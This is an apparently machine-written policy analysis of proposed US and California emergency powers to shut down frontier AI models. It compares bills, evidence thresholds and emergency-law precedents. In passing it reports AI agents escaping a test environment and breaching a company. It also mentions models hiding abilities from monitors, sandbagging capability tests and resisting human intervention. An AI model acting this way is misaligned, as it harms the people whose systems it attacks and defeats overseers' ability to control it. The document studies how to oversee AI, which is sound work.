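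The triggers are much harder to copy for AI. Supervisors could see Silicon Valley Bank UK's cash fall from £2.6 billion to £335 million in a day, and a laboratory can identify a banned chemical. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for loss of control over an AI model. The bills to create AI shutdown powers therefore have to rely more on officials' judgement, and those officials have far less experience than bank supervisors or the DEA. Regular reports from developers could supply some of the missing data, but it would take years to learn which figures are reliable warning signs.

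Bank officials also aimed to keep the service running, acting over a weekend so that customers would notice nothing on Monday, whereas an emergency shutdown order takes a service away. Developers could reduce the harm by keeping an older, safer model ready to take over, as HSBC took over the failed bank's customers. But a shutdown is easier to reverse than a sale, so officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence if they review the order quickly.

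An order against a closed model is easier to enforce than a drug ban, because one company controls the servers it runs on. Once people can download a model, officials face the same problem as the DEA. Someone can alter the model slightly and offer it under a new name, so an order that names only one version would soon be out of date.

Britain could sell Silicon Valley Bank UK partly because supervisors, for reasons unrelated to the emergency, had required the American parent to turn its British branch into a separate company with its own capital. The parent did so in July 2022, eight months before the collapse. Countries that host no frontier AI developer have no such local company to take control of, however well they write their laws.

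## What emergency shutdown powers have been proposed, and how would they be activated?

As of early December 2026, four American proposals would let the authorities issue an emergency shutdown order, which immediately stops or restricts the running or release of an AI model. Two are bills in the House of Representatives, one is a draft from Anthropic, and one comes from a panel advising California's governor. None is law. Anthropic's draft would require a federal judge's order before a model had to stop, while the other three would let officials act first, with court review afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, but it might not apply to that breach.

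### The case for preparing early

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, and use the time to build the legal authority, staff and information they would need to regulate it quickly later. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, chose to emphasise this approach in its 2026 work. The argument starts from four assumptions:

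1. AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or which rules would suit them.
3. Governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such large military uses.
4. They need years to build institutions that can do this well.

If all four hold, a government that waits for clear proof of danger will have to improvise. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly or incompetently, so they think AI companies should want preparation too. They favour measures that place little burden on developers. For instance, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. They are much less worried about the cost to taxpayers, and would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money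 spent on a given measure.

People who trust the market argue that early regulation often does more harm than good. They cite nuclear power, where strict rules may have kept dirtier energy in use. Winter and Bullock largely agree, but reply that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, so a powerful enough technology needs some rules. Other critics want strict rules now, because even a small chance of extinction might outweigh any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also doubt that regulators can predict technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

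Winter and Bullock's reply to people who trust the market seems the stronger of the two. Preparation helps only if there is time between the evidence of danger and the harm, and a model that gains a dangerous ability in a single release may leave no time. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may eventually stop being enough.

One recommended tool is the "if-then commitment", a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. An emergency shutdown power works the same way, with the trigger as its condition. But the power places some burden on businesses even before it is triggered. After the June order against Fable 5, any business that relies on a single model has to plan for losing it, even if officials never use the power again.

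### Four texts compared

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains its hearings and penalties. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act. California's proposal is part of the report "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". In the table, "not reported" means the press accounts and official announcements cited here don't give the detail.

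| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue | Frontier models; definition not reported | Advanced models from major developers; definition not reported |
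| **Trigger** | A listed incident has happened | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| **Who decides** | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
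| **Evidence** | No standard stated | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Not reported | "Compelling" evidence |
| **Court** | After the order | After the order | Before the order | After the order |
| **Measures** | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown | Full or partial limits on development, release or internal use | Suspension | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
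| **Duration** | No limit stated | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Not reported | Until the danger has passed |
| **Maximum penalty** | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violation is a crime | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Status** | In a House committee | In two House committees, with a revision under way | A draft that Anthropic plans to revise | Recommendations only |

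Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text hadn't come out. The changes described in the summary concern state laws, so the July text remains the best guide to the emergency power.

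Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The News International mentions the bill but doesn't describe its terms.

### What counts as an emergency?

The AI Kill Switch Act lets officials give an order only after an incident, while the other three proposals let the authorities act on a risk.

The incidents that allow an order under the Kill Switch Act are the same ones that developers would have to report. Most don't require harm, so the homeland security secretary could stop a model for hiding an ability from its monitors. But if tests showed that a model could design a biological weapon, the secretary would have to wait until it did one of the things that must be reported.

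The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon in ways that aren't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the military's lawful use of a model couldn't justify an order.

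An "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Because these words describe the risk rather than the disaster, a government lawyer could argue that a model able to cripple a power grid poses a present risk, even if nobody is planning an attack. The developer would reply that Congress must have meant a disaster about to happen, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing. The government's reading would give the commerce secretary much wider power, so it would be better for Congress to settle the meaning before a court has to.

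Winter and Bullock warn against fixing the list of covered models in a statute. Their example is California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes other costs, such as earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a spending threshold can go out of date.

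The Kill Switch Act starts from the same $100 million figure, but the homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside its emergency power, even if the evidence of danger is clear.

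Winter and Bullock acknowledge that leaving definitions to officials gives unelected people more say over an important technology. They suggest that legislators keep the delegated power narrow and supervise how officials use it.

### From decision to order

An activation procedure is the set of steps by which an official or court brings an emergency power into use. The FRONTIER Act sets out its procedure in detail:

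1. **Referral.** The largest developers must hire licensed outside evaluators. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.
2. **Notice.** The secretary gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
3. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves the order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days.
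4. **Hearing.** The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, in which the secretary has to justify the order.
5. **Final order.** The secretary makes a written finding, with facts and reasons, and can then extend the restrictions for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
6. **Release.** Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.

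Together, a provisional order and a final order could keep a model offline for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. The secretary would also rule on the developer's request for a hearing, so the first independent review would be in the federal district court in Washington, which would hear any challenge.

The bill does not require the commerce secretary to act on a referral. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire evaluators. The secretary can also stop a smaller developer's model, but would have to learn of the danger some other way, such as from the developer's own incident report.

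The secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or lift it for models with specified safeguards. In June, officials could have used such a power to restrict only Fable 5's cybersecurity answers.

An order would normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Congress would avoid the problem American drug officials had when chemists slightly altered a banned molecule to get around the ban. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could probably keep running it.

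The commerce secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, but has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Users could therefore lose a model for up to 45 days without an official explanation, much as Fable 5's users did for 18 days.

The procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act is shorter. The homeland security secretary consults the other two officials, determines that an incident has occurred, and gives the order. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, the developer must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials check compliance afterwards, with an on-site inspection if necessary.

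The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must keep obeying the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request fails automatically. The developer can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A week could easily pass before the developer knew whether it needed to go to court, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

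California's procedure is less detailed so far. UA.News, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that an order would take effect immediately and that a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident and update its safety guidance. UA.News gives the evidence standard as "compelling", but its report is secondhand, so the proposal may use a different word. The wording will matter in a bill, because a standard such as "credible" would be much easier to meet.

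The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require developers to have verified protocols in place, before any emergency, for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down. Otherwise, officials might give an order that the company had no reliable way to carry out.

### A judge before the order or after it

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not stop a model on its own. The department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and the model would keep running until the judge agreed.

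Requiring a judge to approve a shutdown order before it takes effect protects developers and their customers from a mistaken order, because the judge can ask for the technical evidence first. A review after the order may come too late to help anyone, as in the lawsuit over Fable 5.

If a judge must approve the order first, the government has to go to court every time, whereas if review comes afterwards, the developer has to bring the case. The developer may prefer to negotiate, because the same officials can restrict its next model too. Anthropic negotiated in June, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Under the two House bills and California's proposal, many orders might likewise end without a judge reviewing them.

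Asking a judge first takes time, but American judges can grant a temporary order within hours in an urgent case, sometimes before hearing the other side. To get an order that quickly, the government must have its evidence ready, and the developer holds most of the evidence about a model. In the earlier invented case, 33 days passed between a dangerous event and the government's order. If a judge needed two more days, the delay would be only 6% longer. Officials would save far more time by learning of the event sooner than by skipping the judge.

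A two-day delay matters much more if a model is already attacking hospitals or copying itself to other computers. Prior approval therefore seems best suited to dangers that develop slowly, such as a planned release, and later review to harm that is under way. A law could combine them by letting an order take effect at once but end after, say, 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it. Neither House bill does this. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because its provisional orders expire, but only after 45 days, and the secretary, not a judge, decides whether to extend the restrictions.

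The proposals also differ on whether officials could use another law instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave every existing power in place, so the Commerce Department could still send an export-control letter like the one in June. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce officials could still argue that the Act didn't apply because their concern was foreign military intelligence, one of the legal grounds they cited in June.

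### The Hugging Face breach under each proposal

OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation in which it prompted models to attempt complex attacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released.

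Even if each proposal had been law that month, officials could hardly have sent OpenAI an order before 20 July, when the company traced the attack to its own agents. None of the powers would have prevented the breach, but officials might have used them to restrict the models afterwards.

| | Could an order reach the unreleased model? | Does an incident during a test count? | Would the breach meet the trigger? |
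|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly, as a loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Only if it revealed an imminent risk of something much worse |
| Anthropic's draft | Apparently | Not reported | Only if it revealed an imminent threat of something much worse |
| California report | Probably | Not reported | Probably, as a serious risk of losing human control |

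Three definitions in the **AI Kill Switch Act** cause problems. The first, of a covered company, leaves it unclear whether an order could reach an unreleased model. A covered company must offer a system to others, but the bill defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing. OpenAI might therefore count as a covered company because of ChatGPT, and an order could then reach any of its expensive models, released or not. Broadband Breakfast instead reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude unreleased models.

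The revenue test is similarly ambiguous. A company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means all of a company's large AI systems together, OpenAI almost certainly qualifies. If it means the particular model, GPT-5.6 fails the test because it had no revenue in 2025. On that reading, the emergency power would not cover any new model in the calendar year of its launch, when officials know least about it.

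The second difficulty is the exemption for structured testing, which might also have excluded the Medicare breach. Whether the Hugging Face breach happened "outside" the test depends on whether "outside" refers to the place or the activity. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that it refers to the activity, which would make the breach part of the test and therefore exempt.

Finally, the definition of a loss of control covers a model that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. OpenAI had told the models to find ways into computer systems, so it could argue that they pursued the intended goal against the wrong target. Officials would have a good answer, because the definition also covers a model that alters safety restrictions without permission, and breaking out of a test environment looks like an example. But they would have to argue over the definition's wording during an emergency. The sponsors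 could fix most of these problems by covering any conduct that reaches a system outside the test, and any model that a covered company runs.

The **FRONTIER Act** avoids these problems. An order can restrict a model's development or internal use, and the emergency section has no exemption for testing. But the danger might not have been large enough for an order. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the breach injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so the commerce secretary would have had to argue that models which had just escaped a test and hacked a company might soon do something far worse.

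That argument seems good enough for a provisional order in the first few days, while nobody outside OpenAI knew how the agents had escaped. The argument would have weakened quickly, because OpenAI said it was adding stronger protections around its training and evaluations. If those removed the imminent risk, the secretary would have had to lift the order. A final order would probably have needed evidence that the protections didn't work.

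Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same threshold, but the Commerce Department would also have had to convince a judge before the models had to stop. It would have needed OpenAI's records to make its case, and would have had only a few days to understand them. A judge might reasonably have refused, since OpenAI had admitted the breach and said it was improving its controls.

California's trigger fits the breach best because it covers a serious risk of losing human control, without requiring deaths or a minimum amount of damage. But CalMatters describes the power as applying when companies refuse to contain a system. If refusal becomes a legal condition, a developer that cooperates could avoid an order no matter how dangerous its model had been. That would give developers a reason to cooperate, but officials would have to judge whether the company's own measures were enough.

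### Objections and replies

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) focuses mainly on businesses, because a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act could interrupt work at every company that uses the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring an order to be proportionate to the incident. Officials writing the rules must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. But a duty to consider these things is weak, and the secretary could still shut a model down without arranging a replacement.

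Lieu defends the bill by citing the danger of systems that "resist human intervention" and says the government needs a clear process for stopping them. Moran presents it as a modest measure that lets AI keep advancing under human control. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law currently guarantees that developers can switch off their most powerful models. In Roll Call's report, these supporters defend the principle of a kill switch but don't discuss the testing exemption.

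Most criticism of the FRONTIER Act concerns its effect on state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, Roll Call reports. He praised the Kill Switch Act the following month, so he wasn't objecting to federal power over AI in general. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

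Trahan has since made two concessions on preemption. The July bill limited it to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill also preserved general laws, protections for minors, and state rules for the businesses and people who use AI. Under her November summary, more protective state laws would stand.

Emergency shutdowns aren't among the three subjects, so California could argue that its shutdown power would remain valid even under the July version, although a court might decide that Congress meant its own procedure to be the only one. The state's audit and reporting rules would be more likely to be overridden, and without them officials would have less evidence to support a shutdown order.

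The main problem with Anthropic's draft is the company's own interest in it. Anthropic would have to obey the law it is proposing, and the government had taken its two newest models offline in June. If the draft had been law then, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 imminently threatened to harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Commerce would probably have failed on the public evidence, and the draft would have barred officials from using export controls instead.

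A spokesperson for Anthropic called the policies "sensible" and said they were consistent with the company's published framework for advanced AI. Anthropic may be right about procedure even though it has an interest in the outcome. It knows better than most how much harm an unexplained order can do, and the draft would also expose it to outside evaluators who must report an imminent threat. But the high threshold, prior approval by a judge and ban on every other route each make an order less likely, and all three favour developers. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

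California's report has drawn criticism for dealing only with catastrophic risk. CalMatters notes that it doesn't cover discrimination by automated systems, lost jobs or harm to children. The report's co-authors reply that once the state has qualified auditors to test models for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to have them test for other harms.

Whether one state should have this power is a harder question. Some of the largest AI companies are in California, so a state order could cut off users across the country and abroad who can't vote there. Newsom argues that the federal government has left safety to the companies, and that California can't wait until it is too late. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary state power, but it would be much weaker if Congress passed a shutdown law that officials could use in practice.

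## How certain should officials be before they act, and what should limit them?

Officials can reasonably stop a frontier model on a warning that is probably wrong if the order does little harm compared with the harm it could prevent. But a power that allows this is easy to abuse. During and after COVID-19, courts and voters in two American states cut back their governors' emergency powers. Michigan's experience suggests that a time limit achieves little if officials can use another law once the limit expires.

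### When a warning is worth acting on

A simple rule says when to act on an uncertain warning:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the warning is right, L is the harm the order would prevent, and C is the cost of the order. Dividing both sides by L gives the certainty officials need, which is p > C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain the rule with the example of a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. If precautions cost a tenth of the damage they would prevent, the governor should take them once the probability of a hurricane exceeds 10%.

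L covers only the harm that the order would prevent. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model, an order to its developer prevents little harm, so officials need to be more certain before giving one. C includes the losses of everyone who relies on the model, such as the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find their own weaknesses when the government took it offline in June 2026.

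In a hypothetical example, officials are warned that criminals could use a model to disable hospital systems, causing $2 billion of harm. Taking the model offline would cost its users $5 million a day, and repairing the model would take 20 days. Officials would need three days to check whether the warning is right.

| Order | Cost | Harm prevented if the warning is right | Better than doing nothing if p exceeds |
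|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown for 20 days | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| Block on hacking answers only, for 20 days | $20 million | $1.6 billion | 1.25% |
| Full shutdown for 3 days, extended to 20 only if the check confirms the danger | $15 million, or $100 million if extended | $2 billion | 0.8% |

A partial or short order costs less, so officials need less certainty to justify it. They need the least for the three-day order because they can reverse it before most of the cost builds up. An order that officials can justify with less certainty isn't always the best choice, though. Once p passes 20%, the full 20-day shutdown is better than the 20-day block because the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra $80 million it costs.

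Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened, but no such record exists for AI, so two competent officials might put p at 1% and 10%. They would disagree about a full 20-day shutdown but could still agree on the three-day order, since both estimates are above its 0.8% threshold.

The rule works badly when L is enormous. If L is human extinction, almost any p seems to justify almost any order, including a permanent ban on all AI. Part of the answer is that p must then be the probability of extinction, which is far harder to support than the probability that a model can hack a hospital. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates severe disruption from permanent loss, and argues that no benchmark or uncalibrated score can establish that a model has crossed an existential threshold. It seems safer to base L on the harm that the evidence supports, which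 in most emergencies would be large enough to justify a short order.

### When waiting is worth more

Officials can often wait for better evidence instead of deciding now whether to act. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has value when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Dixit and Pindyck extended the argument in 1994, comparing an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option. An order to delete a model should therefore require much stronger evidence than an order to suspend it.

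Waiting is also risky when the harm is irreversible. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, officials can't take it back, even if they later find evidence that it is dangerous. For such cases, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the principle of accepting some loss now to preserve the present situation while new information comes in. Officials can apply this principle by issuing a short order.

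Suppose p in the hospital example is 10%, and let h be the chance that a real attack happens during the three days of checking. Officials who wait avoid a needless order if the warning is false, but risk the attack if the warning is right.

- **Waiting or a 20-day shutdown:** waiting saves 90% of $100 million, or $90 million on average. It risks 10% × h × $2 billion, or $200 million × h. Waiting is better if h is below 45%.
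- **Waiting or a three-day shutdown:** waiting now saves only 90% of $15 million, or $13.5 million, against the same risk. Waiting is better if h is below about 7%.

Officials who can only choose a long shutdown should therefore wait in many cases where a short one would be worth ordering at once.

Research on climate policy reaches a similar conclusion. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, also treat precaution as justified only under certain conditions. With frontier AI, how quickly officials learn depends heavily on whether they can see the developer's records. If they can't, waiting gives them little new evidence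 while the danger continues.

### Most alarms will be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. In another invented example, 2 of every 100 warnings are real, and a test catches 90% of the real ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| No danger | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |
| Total | 11.6 | 88.4 | 100 |

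Of the roughly 12 warnings that are flagged, fewer than 2 (16%) are real. If officials stopped a model after every flag, about five in six of their orders would be mistakes.

The orders could still be worthwhile. At the costs in the hospital example, a 20-day shutdown makes sense when a warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. Shutting down every flagged model would cost $1.16 billion and prevent $3.6 billion of harm. Without the test, each warning would have only a 2% chance of being right, which is below that threshold.

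Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the condition that a test must meet for acting on it to beat never acting:

H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s]

H is the share of real dangers the test catches, F is the share of false warnings it flags, r is C/L, and s is the share of warnings that are real. In the example, H/F is 9 and only has to exceed 2.6. If just 1 warning in 1,000 were real, H/F would have to exceed about 53, and officials would do better to ignore the test.

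Reducing false flags does more to make flagged warnings reliable than catching the last few real dangers. If the test flagged 5% of false warnings instead of 10%, a flagged warning would be right 27% of the time instead of 16%. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would lift the figure only to 17%. If a second test with the same accuracy also flagged the warning, the figure would rise from 16% to 62%, but only if the two tests made their mistakes independently. Two teams that used the same benchmark would probably repeat each other's errors.

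A government may care less about average losses than about avoiding a catastrophe. Stephenson simulates a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the system flags 8% of the harmless days, but the risk of very large losses is lowest at 23%. A government that mainly fears disaster should therefore accept nearly three times as many false alarms. AI incidents don't fit the model's assumption of a steady run of independent events, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact figures.

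False alarms also make people less willing to obey the next warning, so forecasters can do better by setting their threshold for issuing a warning above C/L, as Roulston and Smith (2004) found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. This matters less for a shutdown order, which a developer must obey whatever it thinks of the last one. But politicians could repeal the power after several expensive mistakes, and employees might stop reporting dangers if they thought officials overreacted.

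### Which evidence should allow an order?

A law can't simply require officials to act when p exceeds C/L, because they could choose figures that justify the order they wanted to issue. It needs a trigger that other people can check. Each main kind of trigger has a different weakness.

| Trigger | How fast it is | How someone could game it | What happens with an unforeseen danger |
|---|---|---|---|
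| A measured capability | Fast, and possible before any harm, if the test is ready | The developer trains the model to score below the threshold | The trigger fails if nobody has built the right test |
| An observed incident | Slow, since something must go wrong first and somebody must notice | The developer avoids looking, or calls the incident part of a test | It works if the law defines incidents broadly |
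| An expert finding | Days or weeks | The government or the companies influence who sits on the panel | It works if the experts recognise the danger |
| An official's judgement | Hours | An official exaggerates a danger to punish a company | It works, but so does a false claim of danger |

A capability threshold is hard to apply, though it looks the most objective. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. They also warn that disputes over a threshold can block action, as has happened in climate negotiations. METR gave two estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours. If a law had set the threshold at 100 hours, lawyers could have argued for months about which estimate applied.

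Mengesha and colleagues emphasise that thresholds let a government decide in advance who will act and how, without having to predict when. This makes thresholds well suited to triggering closer monitoring, where a wrong measurement does little damage. But if they are the only trigger for a shutdown, officials cannot order one in response to a danger that nobody thought to measure.

An incident is better evidence than a test score, but it may come too late. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and an incident trigger would have been useless until then. The usual problem with expert findings, as with the EU's scientific panel, is that the experts have no deadline for deciding. Officials acting on their own judgement took about a day to halt Fable 5, and outsiders still can't tell whether that was the right decision.

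A sensible law could combine these triggers. An official's written judgement would be enough for an order lasting a few days, but any extension would need a finding by experts outside the government department and the company. Officials could then respond quickly to something new, but couldn't keep a model offline for long on their own judgement alone.

### The civil-liberties case

The Cato Institute worries that growing fear of AI will lead governors and federal officials to declare an emergency before there is one. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. Many state emergency laws would make such a declaration easy. Legislators wrote them for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but the definitions often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property.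 A declaration can let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

The Cato Institute's objection to export controls also applies to vague emergency powers. An administration could call a model dangerous when its real complaint is that the model seems "too woke" or spreads misinformation. Cato considers much AI development and use to be expression that the First Amendment protects. It also describes "jawboning", in which officials threaten sanctions to obtain a nominally voluntary agreement.

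The free-speech objection is strongest against an order that shuts down a whole model, because users lose its political, artistic and scientific answers along with the dangerous ones. An order that blocks only help with cyberattacks would be easier to defend. But a narrow order doesn't remove the danger of jawboning, in which officials pressure a company informally, because the company may give in before they issue any order.

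Cato's proposals for state emergency powers over AI deal with most of these concerns:

- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety wouldn't be enough, nor would a laboratory's internal warning that nobody else had examined.
- **Approval by legislators.** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it.
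- **Limits on duration and scope.** Every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the tools available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking property.

Cato answers the objection about speed by saying that a governor could still respond in the first hours of a crisis. This is true of the last two proposals, but the first could cause delay, because the company may hold all the evidence on the first day and independent experts would need time to examine it. Allowing the company's own warning to support a short-term order would solve this without giving up Cato's main protection.

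### How Michigan's governor got around a 28-day limit

Michigan entered the pandemic with two emergency laws. A 1976 law limited an emergency to 28 days unless the legislature extended it. A 1945 law, passed after unrest in Detroit, had no such limit. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, declared an emergency in March 2020, and the Republican-led legislature refused to extend it past 30 April. She then relied on the 1945 law and issued 123 more orders, according to Bridge Michigan. The Mackinac Center, which called the older law her "backup plan", opposed her orders in court.

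On 2 October, 155 days after the legislature's cut-off date, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against the governor. The ABA Journal's *Michigan governor exceeded her authority to issue COVID-19 orders* reports that the justices held unanimously that the 1976 law didn't allow the extension, and struck down the 1945 law by 4 votes to 3. The majority objected that the 1945 law handed the legislature's powers to the governor indefinitely. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, dissenting, accused the majority of inventing a constitutional rule to strike down a 75-year-old law. The legislature repealed the law in July 2021.

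The restrictions hardly stopped. Three days after the ruling, the state's health director used a third law, passed after the 1918 influenza pandemic, to issue an order that required masks and limited gatherings and bars. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *MDHHS issues Emergency Order designed to protect the health and safety* (2020) describes the order as "largely" reinstating the earlier rules.

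People who favour a dedicated AI shutdown power argue that, without one, officials use broader laws. The June order against Fable 5 supports their argument, since the Commerce Department used an export law that Congress hadn't written for this purpose. But in Michigan, Whitmer had a power with clear limits, and when it ran out she used another that had no such limits. A narrow AI power would probably restrain officials only if it also barred them from using other laws to get around its limits.

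A complete ban on using other laws, like the one in Anthropic's draft, could leave officials unable to act if the new power didn't cover an unforeseen danger. Another law can also be a better fit, as it was for Michigan's last order. The health director issued it under the state's epidemic law, and it ended on 30 October.

### How Pennsylvania limited renewals

Pennsylvania's reform suggests a narrower restriction. Before 2021, the state's governor could declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it without the legislature's approval. In June 2020 legislators voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, but Governor Tom Wolf vetoed their resolution, and they fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

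On 18 May 2021 Pennsylvania voters approved two constitutional amendments on emergency declarations. Declarations now last 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and a simple majority of legislators can end one at any time. The governor also can't issue a new declaration on "the same or substantially similar facts" without the legislature's approval. The 21-day limit passed by 52% to 48% in the certified vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Question 2, Emergency Declarations Amendment (May 2021)*. Legislators used their new power to end the COVID-19 declaration the following month (Spotlight PA, 2021).

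An AI law could borrow the rule about similar facts, so that if an order against a model expired, officials couldn't use another law to restrict the same model for the same reason. They could still respond to a different danger.

Pennsylvania also shows how a temporary emergency can become routine. Wolf declared an emergency over opioid addiction in January 2018, and the state extended it 15 times. Under the new limit, it expired on 25 August 2021 because the legislature declined to extend it, according to the Pennsylvania Medical Society's *PA’s Opioid Disaster Declaration Ended on Aug. 25*. The danger hadn't necessarily passed, since Wolf had said that the pandemic was increasing overdose deaths, as CBS News' *Pennsylvania's Years-Long Opioid Disaster Declaration Ends* reports.

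Opponents of the amendments had warned about this. Margo Davidson, a Democratic legislator, asked what would happen on day 22 of an emergency, and Wolf pointed out that a disaster might prevent legislators from meeting. Ryan Aument, a Republican senator, replied that the governor could still act but would have to justify his actions to the people's representatives.

### What each safeguard does to speed

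A sunset clause doesn't delay an order, and officials may act sooner if they know that a mistaken order will expire automatically. However, a restricted model could return because nobody voted in time to extend the order. If Congress had to ratify a federal order within 14 days, an order issued in late September 2026 might have lapsed while House members were campaigning. A judge is easier to reach at short notice, so it seems better to have a court approve the first extension of an order against a single model. Legislators could vote on longer or broader restrictions.

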